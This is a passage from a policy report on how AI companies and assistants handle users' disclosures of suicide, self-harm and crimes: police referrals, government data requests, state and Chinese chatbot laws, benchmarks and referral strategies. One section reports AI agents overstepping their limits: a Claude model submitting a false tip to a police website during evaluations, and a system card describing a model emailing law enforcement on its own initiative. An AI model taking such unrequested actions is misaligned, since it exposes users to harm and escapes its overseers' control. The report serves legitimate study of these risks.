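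O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already revised the criteria several months earlier, with help from mental health and law enforcement experts, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the banned account. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current process. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, pass the most worrying ones on for deeper investigation, and notify the police when they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to talk to someone and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. It also mentions alerts to the parents of teenagers and an upcoming Trusted Contact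 feature for adults, but doesn't mention reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police.

The adult self-harm rule probably still stands. The April post neither repeats nor withdraws it, and everything in the post about contacting the police concerns harm to others. But OpenAI said only that it "currently" follows this rule, so it could change its practice without breaking a promise.

### A report that travelled from OpenAI to Brazil

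The rule also gives little protection to someone who threatens both themselves and another person. A Brazilian farmer spent almost two months sending ChatGPT messages that the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life, according to BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*. OpenAI told the FBI. The FBI alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the Civil Police of Espírito Santo state arrested him, according to Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026).

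He spent 54 days in custody. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the authorities released him in August with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts consulted by Diniz (2026) in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* also stressed that it is important to analyse the complete conversation.

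A user's messages can be hard to interpret without the assistant's replies. "Yes, all of them" could answer a question about pills or about homework. The replies can also show whether the user was writing fiction, or whether the assistant had encouraged them.

OpenAI's decision to report is easy to defend because an eight-year-old can't protect himself from his father. But similar criteria could apply to a woman with severe postpartum depression who writes that she has taken pills and that her baby would be better off dead too. A report might save them both, but if she lived in Dhaka, it could also alert the police to a suicide attempt that OpenAI would not otherwise have reported.

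OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo points out, it didn't disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing figures by country.

A user can't find out whether OpenAI would contact the police where they live. Canada is the only foreign country where it has promised direct contacts, and the Brazilian case went through the FBI. When OpenAI passes information to an American agency, that agency can decide whether the Ugandan police, for example, are a safe recipient, so OpenAI may never have to make that decision itself.

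### Rules at other companies

Anthropic's written policy gives it more discretion. Since 8 July 2026, its consumer privacy policy has allowed it to share conversations with the police on its own initiative, without a court order, if it has a "good faith belief" that this is justified, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business or developer accounts.

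According to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, Anthropic could already disclose conversations when it judged this necessary for safety, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. "Safety" could include the user's own, so this wording leaves more room for a report about a suicidal adult than OpenAI's stated practice does. The wording doesn't show that Anthropic makes such reports, and the company has a separate protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

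Older technology companies have long treated suicide as a reason to involve the authorities. Google's general page on government requests has listed suicide prevention as an emergency in which it may give information to an agency. Facebook, now part of Meta, announced in November 2017 that it had worked with first responders on more than 100 welfare checks in a month after its software detected worrying posts. Neither company designed these practices for chatbots, but both now run one, so OpenAI's statement about privacy doesn't necessarily describe the whole industry.

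Child sexual abuse material is an exception to this discretion. OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house, which reviews each report and sends it to law enforcement. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities* quotes a similar commitment from Anthropic that also covers coercing or enticing a minor into sexual activity. OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, far more than it made about violence.

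These reports protect children, but they can also expose a teenager who has harmed nobody. If a 17-year-old in Uganda uploads an intimate picture of himself with his boyfriend and asks for advice, the report may contain the picture and his personal details. If it reached the Ugandan police, they would have evidence of an offence that carries a life sentence for adults.

### When a government asks for the chats

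Under OpenAI's policy, in effect since January (OpenAI, 2026), American authorities need at least a subpoena to get account details, such as a name or payment record, and a warrant or its equivalent to get conversations. Most users outside Europe have a contract with OpenAI's American company, so their own governments have to approach a foreign firm.

OpenAI may answer a government outside the United States directly, but only if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law, international human rights laws and norms, and OpenAI's own terms and principles. Otherwise, the government has to use a treaty or another official channel to obtain American legal process. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI Ireland, which has similar rules under Irish law.

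If a Bangladeshi court ordered OpenAI to produce the student's chats for a case under section 309, the order might well be valid in Bangladesh. Whether OpenAI complied would then depend largely on the human rights condition, and the company doesn't list the offences for which it would refuse. Kenya's High Court held that punishing attempted suicide violates the rights to health and dignity, but it was applying Kenya's constitution. Uganda's Constitutional Court found that countries disagree about whether human rights law protects sexual orientation, and a Ugandan prosecutor could quote that finding to OpenAI. The company's lawyers would have to take a side, perhaps without the public hearing about it.

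The official channel may protect such users better than OpenAI's own judgement does. Treaties on legal assistance often let a country refuse to help when the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, and an American court has little reason to issue a warrant over a suicide attempt in Dhaka.

The foreign test does not help a user in an American state that prosecutes people over pregnancies. The human rights condition also applies to domestic requests, but a court may punish a company that defies a valid American warrant. The company may also not know what the case is about, as Meta said of the warrants for the Burgess messages.

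In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a court order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury to "a person", which can mean the user. The officer requesting the data has to explain the emergency and why there is no time for legal process. If a father in Dhaka found a suicide note and his daughter was missing, the police could ask OpenAI for information that might help find her. That information could save her life, but the police who received it would also be the force that enforces section 309. The adult self-harm rule would not prevent this disclosure, because it only limits what OpenAI volunteers.

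OpenAI publishes counts every six months. The figures for late 2025 come from its report on government requests, and those for 2026 come from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Conversations and files | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
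| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

OpenAI agreed to only one emergency request in ten in late 2025, which suggests that it doesn't grant them automatically. It disclosed data in response to 83% of content demands. Total requests across the three types rose from 309 to 794 between the two periods. The table leaves out American national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range (0 to 249 for late 2025).

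These numbers are tiny for a service with over a billion weekly users, and few people who disclose an overdose or an abortion will have a government request their chats. But the counts don't show the countries or the suspected offences, so it is unclear whether any request concerned the kinds of disclosure this report covers. They also exclude every case in which the police read the conversation on the user's phone.

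OpenAI made over 200 reports on its own initiative in three months, while governments made 146 demands for content in the preceding six months. OpenAI may therefore now contact the police about users' conversations more often than the police ask for them.

OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar commitment. Notice gives users a chance to find a lawyer, but they may not be able to delete the data, because American authorities can have OpenAI preserve it for 90 days, and then for another 90, while seeking a warrant.

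### Why a chat isn't like a talk with a doctor

Doctors and lawyers have a duty to keep what patients and clients tell them confidential, and in many legal systems a rule called privilege can also prevent a court from demanding it as evidence. Both protections depend on a relationship with a professional whom the law recognises. An AI assistant may give the same advice as a doctor, but it has no licence and no patients, so the law generally treats the conversation as an ordinary business record.

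Altman argues that conversations with AI should have the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers, and wrote that OpenAI was lobbying policymakers for this. People now tell chatbots things they once told only a professional, and fear of disclosure discourages honesty in both settings.

His proposal would protect the users discussed here less than it seems to. It would let human reviewers read a conversation in some cases, including when someone's life is threatened, which would presumably cover many suicidal users. An American privilege also wouldn't bind a court in Dhaka or Kampala. And treating chatbots like professionals wouldn't guarantee secrecy where the state has already made exceptions to professional confidentiality. If Singapore gave chatbots the same status as doctors, for example, it might also give AI companies the doctor's duty to report suspected addicts.

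### Agents that contact the authorities themselves

A human reviewer looks at a case before OpenAI alerts a relative or reports a threat to the police. An AI agent, a model that can operate a browser or other software, may contact someone without human review. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

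The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the incidents' overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

The incidents came from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal work, and the tip was false, so this was not a case of an assistant informing on its user. But it shows that a model can send a message to the police without anyone intending it or noticing for weeks. If the message had contained a real name, an address and an account of an overdose, officers might have acted on it.

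Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a safety report on the model, describes tests in which users were committing serious wrongdoing. When the model had access to a computer's command line and was told to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, including emailing law enforcement. The scenarios were artificial, and nothing in them suggests that a model would treat a suicide attempt as wrongdoing. But training shapes when a model involves the police, and the result may not match the law or the dangers where the user lives.

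The more likely problem is an agent that passes on a user's disclosures while trying to help. ChatGPT Work, the version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, can visit public websites through its own browser, which OpenAI leaves on by default even for teenagers with linked accounts. Someone who types "please get me help" might want a list of phone numbers, but an agent could open a contact form, enter the user's name and summarise what they had disclosed. OpenAI's rule on self-harm describes what the company refers to the police, and it is unclear whether the rule would restrain an agent acting on a user's instruction. If the student in Dhaka typed that request, the agent could send her account of the pills to the police while she was still deciding whether to call 999.

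## How rules written in one country become global defaults

The advice that the student in Dhaka receives follows rules written in other countries. American states require chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The companies put similar instructions in their rulebooks and consult clinicians about the wording, and researchers then test whether the models comply. At each stage, people can build in assumptions that are true where they live, such as that nobody is charged with a crime after calling an ambulance.

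### What California and New York require

California's main law on the subject is *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243. It bars companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot must show a notice that refers them to crisis services, "including a suicide hotline or crisis text line". This applies to adults as well as children. Companies must publish their protocols, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

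New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) gives 988 as an example but also allows "other appropriate crisis services". Neither state requires companies to refer users to a service in the user's country, or to find out whether the service calls the police.

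The two laws cover different products. California's definition includes any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that. The definition in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems that also ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. The maker of a general assistant therefore has a better argument that its product falls outside New York's law than California's. An industry group told Californian lawmakers that their definition was too broad and recommended New York's instead, according to a California State Assembly analysis of a later bill.

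New York's law protects only people who use an AI companion within the state. California's SB 243 is less clear. It applies to companies that make a chatbot available to "a user in the state", but its referral duty concerns "users", which the law doesn't define. Read literally, the law could require a company with one customer in Los Angeles to have a referral protocol for its whole platform. A court would probably read the duty more narrowly, because American courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders.

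Even on the narrow reading, companies have reasons to apply the same protocol everywhere. A company risks a lawsuit if it fails to refer a suicidal Californian, but neither law penalizes it for showing a hotline to a user abroad who didn't need one. Californians also travel and use VPNs, so a company that switched the protocol off outside the state would sometimes switch it off for them. It is simpler to look for suicidal messages in every conversation and change only the phone number. OpenAI does roughly this, using ThroughLine to provide helplines based on the user's location.

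ChatGPT was already recommending 988 to Sophie Rottenberg before she died in February 2025, so the laws didn't create the practice, but they make it harder to abandon. Other states are adding to the pressure. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026 and that the Trump administration asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from chatbots.

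### Adam's Law

California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Senator Steve Padilla, who co-authored the law, hoped it would become a "national blueprint" (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said afterwards that the law would "set the standard for AI youth safety". Rules negotiated by Californian lawmakers and American companies could become the standard for teenagers elsewhere.

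The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's referral duty and adds stricter rules for children from July 2027. If a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, provided that this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a quick way to connect to "988 or equivalent", or do both. The exception matters for the girl in Kampala whose father has found out about her girlfriend, because a company that applied it worldwide would have to consider whether he was the threat before alerting him.

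However, a later part of the same law omits the exception for a parent who might hurt the child. If a company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves on the basis of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent "if practicable". It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The record may help a grieving family hold the company to account, but a surviving teenager may not want the police or a parent to have it.

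Another provision could suppress accurate warnings. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns with a qualified professional or appropriate adult. This is a sensible response to chatbots that isolate teenagers. But suppose a 17-year-old in Singapore asks whether to tell a doctor about smoking methamphetamine. The doctor must report it, and a cautious company that uses a single model for all countries might train the model to leave that out.

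Under Adam's Law, a rule for one group can also become the rule for everyone, because a company can avoid determining users' ages by applying the protections for children to all its users. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18, but the exemption is partial. A company that bars children can skip the crisis protocol, but it still has to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child.

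### China's rules on contacting families

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require companies to contact someone the user knows. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or services that answer factual questions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Five agencies, including the police ministry, issued them.

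An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this requirement striking and logistically complicated, and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The draft also required minors and elderly people to name a guardian or emergency contact when they registered.

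The final text drops the human takeover but extends the requirement for contacts. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated it in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 12 requires companies to collect necessary information from users, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, and isn't limited to young or elderly users. Article 13 requires companies to respond to a user's extreme emotions with soothing replies and encouragement to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.

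Article 13 calls for companies to protect users' privacy, but it has no explicit exception for a dangerous guardian or an adult who objects. It also does not specify how much the company should tell the contact. A user of a Chinese companion app may therefore have much less control over who finds out than a user of OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which is optional and sends no transcript.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), by a researcher at Fudan University, argues that the United States and China start from different ideas of the user. On this account, American law leaves people to manage their own relationships with AI and steps in mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide. China's draft treated the user as vulnerable and as part of a family and society that the rules should support. This difference explains why American law requires a hotline number while China's draft required a call to a relative.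 But the American approach isn't as neutral as this suggests, because a duty to name a hotline also depends on a belief about who will help.

China's rules are less likely to reach the student in Dhaka. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't apply to providers outside China, and the text covers only services offered to the public there. The rules would matter abroad if a Chinese company exported a companion app without changing its registration form. A gay user in Kampala who had to name an emergency contact might well enter a relative without thinking about what an alert could reveal.

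### Company rulebooks

Anthropic has published a protocol on "suicidal ideation, suicide, and self-harm risk", a title that closely follows the wording of California's SB 243. The company probably wrote it at least partly to meet that law's duty to publish one, but its stated commitment covers "users who interact with Claude", not just Californians. Anthropic promises measures to connect users with crisis support "where appropriate". That phrase lets the company treat countries differently, but it doesn't specify which services are inappropriate.

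The companies' broader rulebooks contain similar instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs it to direct users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict the topics it discusses but can't switch this off. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, called for models to offer crisis resources where applicable, ideally ones suited to the user's location.

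A minimum that no business can remove is valuable. If a Bangladeshi company ran a homework app on Claude and a pupil wrote that she had swallowed pills, the app should tell her to get emergency help. The request for local resources also goes beyond what California requires, and would correct the default to American helplines that Hart and others found in their tests. But a model can follow both instructions and still direct a user who mentions last year's suicide attempt to the police, because Dhaka's emergency number, 999, reaches them.

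### Whose clinical advice the models follow

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians had helped it change ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. They came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even trained clinicians often disagreed about what a good reply was.

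Sixty countries is a broad base, but the number doesn't show how many of the clinicians had worked where a suicide attempt is a crime, or whether OpenAI asked them about such laws. Clinicians also know more about treatment than policing, so a psychiatrist who can judge whether a reply sounds compassionate may not know who answers the emergency number in another country.

Researchers also borrow from mental health first aid, which teaches ordinary people how to support someone in distress until professional help is available. It began as a training course in Australia in 2000. Benson and colleagues used three sets of its guidelines as background for their tests of referrals. Researchers connected with Mental Health First Aid International wrote the guidelines using the Delphi method, in which a panel votes on proposed advice over several rounds. The panels had 53 members for depression, 30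 for panic attacks and 76 for suicidal thoughts. Each panel had a group of practitioners and a group of people with experience of the condition, and the guidelines included only advice that at least 80% of each group supported.

This procedure filters out eccentric advice well, but it could also filter out advice that matters in only a few countries. If a panellist from Bangladesh proposed checking whether the emergency number reaches the police, members from countries where that rarely matters might reasonably vote against it. The guidelines also tell first aiders to offer resources even to someone who is hesitant. Hesitation can be a symptom of depression or a sensible response to section 309. A first aider who lives in the same town may know which it is, but an assistant usually has only the user's words.

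Other professional codes have been applied abroad more directly. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier safety test built from real Chinese counselling conversations. The test took its categories of unsafe behaviour from the American Psychological Association's ethical guidelines, so a Chinese model could be marked down for breaking an American professional rule.

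### What PsychEthicsBench measured

Shen and colleagues built a test around Australian rules to see how models handle a country whose standards differ from America's. In their example, many American states allow involuntary treatment mainly on the grounds of imminent risk, whereas Australian law also considers whether treatment is necessary and whether the person's ability to make decisions is impaired. The same disclosure could therefore lead to detention in one country and not the other.

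The researchers collected 392 ethical principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote questions based on these principles and graded each other's, and the researchers discarded the weaker ones. Including 63 sample questions from Australia's national psychology exam, the final set had 1,377 multiple-choice and 2,612 open-ended questions. The researchers tested 14 models on them, including general, medical and mental health models. Every open-ended prompt told the model to answer "in the context of Australia".

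Nearly all the models brought up American institutions or services anyway. One reply gave the number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The models didn't default to Chinese or European ones in the same way, which suggests that the mistake comes from the large share of American material in their training data.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of this bias than for its size. The researchers counted American phrases, so a reply that correctly explained that 988 doesn't work in Australia could have added to the total. The models they tested had at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading assistants have, and none was among the products that most people use.

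The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence of a problem with location. Shen and colleagues asked the models the same questions with and without the instruction to answer for Australia, and concluded that the instruction made the task harder. But the share of fully correct answers differed by only about 0.8 percentage points on average, and four of the 14 models did better with the instruction. Naming the country therefore made little difference to how well the models knew its professional rules.

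Models designed for mental health weren't safer either. Qwen2.5-14B, a general model, broke none of the test's ethical rules on 85% of the open-ended questions. For Crispers-14B, a mental health model built from it, the figure was 65%. Adapting a model using therapy conversations may therefore weaken its ethical judgement.

PsychEthicsBench at least penalises a reply that treats American services or law as if they applied in Australia. Extending it to Bangladesh would require adding local phone numbers and also considering what could happen to the user after the call, including prosecution.

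### What a hotline count leaves out

Most other tests of referrals check only whether the reply contains one. The grader, a person or another language model, reads the conversation but never calls the number. Such a grader would pass a reply that gave the student 999 for last year's attempt, as it would a reply that named a British ambulance service for a user in London. It might fail a reply that first asked the student whether she was still in danger, because that reply contained no number.

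Training a model to score well on these tests would teach it to name services, whether or not they were safe to call. Benson and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they measure how often models refer users but don't assume that more referrals are better. Other researchers and journalists have reported missing referrals as failures, which is reasonable for a user who has just taken an overdose but not for every disclosure.

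Governments will soon count referrals in a similar way. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and California will publish the data. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a public annual report on referrals, according to BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026). California prohibits personal information in its reports, which protects users. But the required figures don't include how many people called, whether anyone answered or whether police came. A company that halved its referrals by dropping the useless ones could look worse than one that gave a hotline number in response to every sad message.

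### Four hidden assumptions

These laws, rulebooks and tests mostly work well when four things are true of the user. Each can be false abroad and is also false for some people in the United States.

| Assumption | An example abroad | An example in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services are benign | Bangladesh's 999 reaches the police who enforce section 309 | Officers revived a pregnant woman after an overdose, then charged her |
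| Confidentiality is enforceable | Doctors in Singapore must report suspected addicts | Hospital staff have reported patients over suspected abortions |
| Parents are safe | A father in Kampala may be the reason for his daughter's distress | A family may throw out a child whom a police visit reveals to be trans |
| The disclosed act is lawful | At least 23 countries outlaw suicide or attempted suicide | Possessing heroin is a crime, and South Carolina bans most abortions after about six weeks |

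The American examples show that keeping the American default and making exceptions for a list of dangerous countries wouldn't solve the problem, because such a list wouldn't help a pregnant woman in Charleston who uses methamphetamine. The two situations still aren't equal. A person who survives a suicide attempt in Ohio doesn't normally have to fear a charge for the attempt itself, and most American parents who receive an alert will try to help.

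The assumptions can also be wrong at the same time. If a married woman in Dubai is raped, the police may treat the assault as consensual sex outside marriage, and she may be unable to rely on the hospital to keep it confidential or on her husband for help. An assistant that replaced each unsafe referral with the next on a standard list could suggest the police, a doctor and her family without finding anyone safe.

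### The case for one default

Companies have good reasons to use the same rule everywhere, including speed. The accountant in Bangladesh who had swallowed sleeping pills needed someone to reach him, not a discussion of the penal code. Someone losing consciousness may send only one more message, and could die if the assistant uses that exchange to ask about legal status.

A simple rule is also more reliable. Models already fail to refer many people whose distress they detect, and every condition added to the rule is another chance to apply it wrongly. A model told to withhold emergency numbers in countries with harsh laws might withhold them from a user who was dying. A company can also test one rule thoroughly, while a separate rule for each country and type of disclosure would leave many combinations untested.

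The third reason is legal certainty. A company that always names a crisis service can easily show a California court that it followed its protocol. It would be much harder to defend withholding a crisis number from a suicidal user because staff had misread a foreign law, and the user's family would also have a strong moral complaint.

These arguments are convincing for an overdose in progress, but much weaker for a suicide attempt last year, an addiction that has lasted months or a teenager's question about her girlfriend. In those conversations the assistant has time to ask a question, and the wrong referral may do more harm than a slower one.

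They also support offering help everywhere more than they support naming the same contact everywhere. Staff can check in advance who answers each emergency number, so varying the contact needn't slow the conversation. The American laws don't force companies to name the police either. California lets them choose among crisis services, and New York asks for "appropriate" ones. But neither law penalises a company for a referral that gets the user arrested, so the company has a legal reason to worry about failing to refer people and little legal reason to worry about where it sends them.

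Adam's Law could partly correct this for children in California. From July 2027, companies that allow child users must assess the risk of foreseeable physical harm, severe psychological harm and highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. A parental alert that exposed a gay teenager to a violent father could fall under all three. If companies take the assessment seriously, they will have to examine what happens after a notification. They could do the same for teenagers in Kampala, although California can't require it.

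## How an assistant should respond

A company that knows who answers each referral number still has to decide what its assistant should write. The assistant could always give the standard referral, add a plain warning about reporting, ask about location and safety first, or change the service by jurisdiction. None of these policies suits both a student who has just swallowed pills and one who describes an attempt from last year.

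### Four policies

Assistants now almost always give the standard referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each beginning with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Always giving the referral is fast, easy to test and right for someone who has just taken an overdose. It fails when the number reaches the police and the user isn't dying, and it achieves nothing if the user won't call.

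A plain warning lets users decide what to reveal before they reveal it. Clinicians already give such warnings, and one professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed tells all her patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. Users seem to want similar candour from AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Of seven qualities in a reply, they rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest, openness about the limits of privacy second, and warmth last. But a warning can deter someone from calling an ambulance, and it is of little use without an alternative. If an assistant told the student in Dhaka only that 999 reaches the police, she would be more afraid and still not know whom to call.

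An assistant that first asks where users are and whether they are safe can avoid defaulting to American advice and can tell a past suicide attempt from a current one. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside advised that a chatbot should first work out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. One of the clinicians in Tang's study asks clients whether they have a plan, the means to carry it out and a previous attempt, and she grows more concerned with each yes. She may also ask them to rate their intent from one to five, with five meaning an attempt is under way. The weakness of this policy is that the questions take time during an overdose.

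Referring users to different services in different jurisdictions addresses the legal risk most directly. It also fits the recommendation of more than 30 experts, who met in January 2026 with WHO support, to tailor mental health tools to culture, language and context (WHO, *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being*, 2026). One participant, Caroline Figueroa, said consensus was urgently needed on crisis referral frameworks, so companies don't yet have an agreed standard to copy. The policy fails when the law has changed, when a VPN hides the user's country or when the only service is the police. Laws on chatbots may also conflict. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists contradictory mandates across jurisdictions among the problems companies face.

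A company can combine these policies. If someone may die soon, the assistant should give the standard emergency referral at once. Otherwise it has time to ask a question, check the service and explain what the service might report.

### Acting as a bridge to human help

Many users won't call a helpline, whichever number they are given. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep. However, 60% took another useful step: 22% tried a coping technique, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative.

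Ajmani and colleagues propose that assistants act as a bridge to human help. The assistant would help the user decide whom to contact, how to reach them and what to say. One of the mental health experts they interviewed suggested asking whether the user has a person or place to go to the next day. The researchers accept that this may not suit an emergency.

Some evidence supports the idea. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The survey can't show that the suggestions caused the contact, because people with supportive friends may get more such suggestions.

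Both samples were American, and only four of Ajmani's respondents said they had turned to AI while actively suicidal. Helping a user reach another person is also only as safe as that person. One respondent was distressed about being LGBTQ, hadn't come out and lived in a homophobic area, so family and friends were no help.

Chatbots rarely ask what is stopping someone from seeking help. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked about barriers. The simulated user turned down each referral up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. The researchers tested the models through a developer interface, without the extra instructions that consumer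 apps may add.

Asking the student in Dhaka what is stopping her from seeking help would be more useful than repeating 999 ten times or dropping the subject after one refusal. Repeating the number would be useless if she were describing last year's attempt, and if she had just taken pills, she could die if the assistant dropped the subject. Someone in Varadarajan's survey feared that a hospital admission would leave a husband with Alzheimer's without care. That person needs a carer for the night as well as a phone number. A user who says the police are the obstacle needs to know who will answer the call.

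An assistant could go further and connect the call itself. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings AI companies and outside experts together, compares this to a "warm handoff", in which a clinician personally connects a patient to the next service. It cites research that warm handoffs work better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. But an instant connection gives the user no time to find out whether the service calls the police. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to a suicidal disclosure, 22% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. An assistant should therefore offer the connection and explain it before making it.

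### Comparing two services

A simple formula shows why the best service depends on the danger:

value = chance the user makes contact × (benefit of contact − chance of legal action × harm of that action)

Suppose saving the user's life with certainty is worth 100 points, and an arrest or criminal record subtracts 20. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation and service | Chance of contact | Benefit | Chance of legal action | Harm | Value |
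|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger: confidential helpline | 0.6 | 5 | 0.01 | 20 | 2.88 |
| Low danger: police-run number | 0.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 20 | −0.60 |
| Death is near: confidential helpline | 0.6 | 10 | 0.01 | 20 | 5.88 |
| Death is near: police-run number | 0.3 | 60 | 0.20 | 20 | 16.80 |

At low danger, the police-run number has a negative value because the expected legal harm (0.20 × 20 = 4 points) exceeds the caller's small benefit. When death is near, the number can bring an ambulance, so its value rises to 0.3 × (60 − 4) = 16.8 points, almost three times the helpline's. Even if legal action were certain, the number would still be worth 0.3 × (60 − 20) = 12 points and rank first.

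When death is near, users' fear of the police lowers the value of the police-run number more than the expected legal harm does. The expected legal harm lowers it by only 1.2 points, from 18 to 16.8. If users were as willing to call this number as the helpline, its value would double to 33.6, so fear lowers it by 16.8 points. If fear cut the chance of contact to below about one in ten, the helpline would have the higher value, although it can't treat poisoning. The assistant should then look for another way to get the user the same care, such as asking a neighbour to drive them to hospital.

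At low danger, fear has the opposite effect. Doubling the chance that a user contacts the police-run number lowers the value of that referral from −0.6 to −1.2, because more people make a call that harms them on average. Encouraging a reluctant user to call is therefore harmful when danger is low, although it helps when danger is higher.

An accurate description of a service can also make people more likely to contact it. When Aubel and colleagues asked 250 Californians what would affect their decision to use 988, 79% said it was very important that the person could speak to a counsellor immediately, and 72% said it was very important that there would be no bill. An assistant that knows a helpline is free and open should say so, as well as explaining the line's policy on involving the police.

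Nobody has measured most of the formula's quantities for Dhaka or Kampala, so a company would have to estimate them. The formula also counts only effects on the user. If a child or partner is in danger too, the benefit to them of contact could outweigh the user's legal risk. A company should use the formula to check its reasoning in advance, rather than have the model calculate a score during a conversation.

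### An ordered procedure

The comparison suggests an order for the assistant's decisions:
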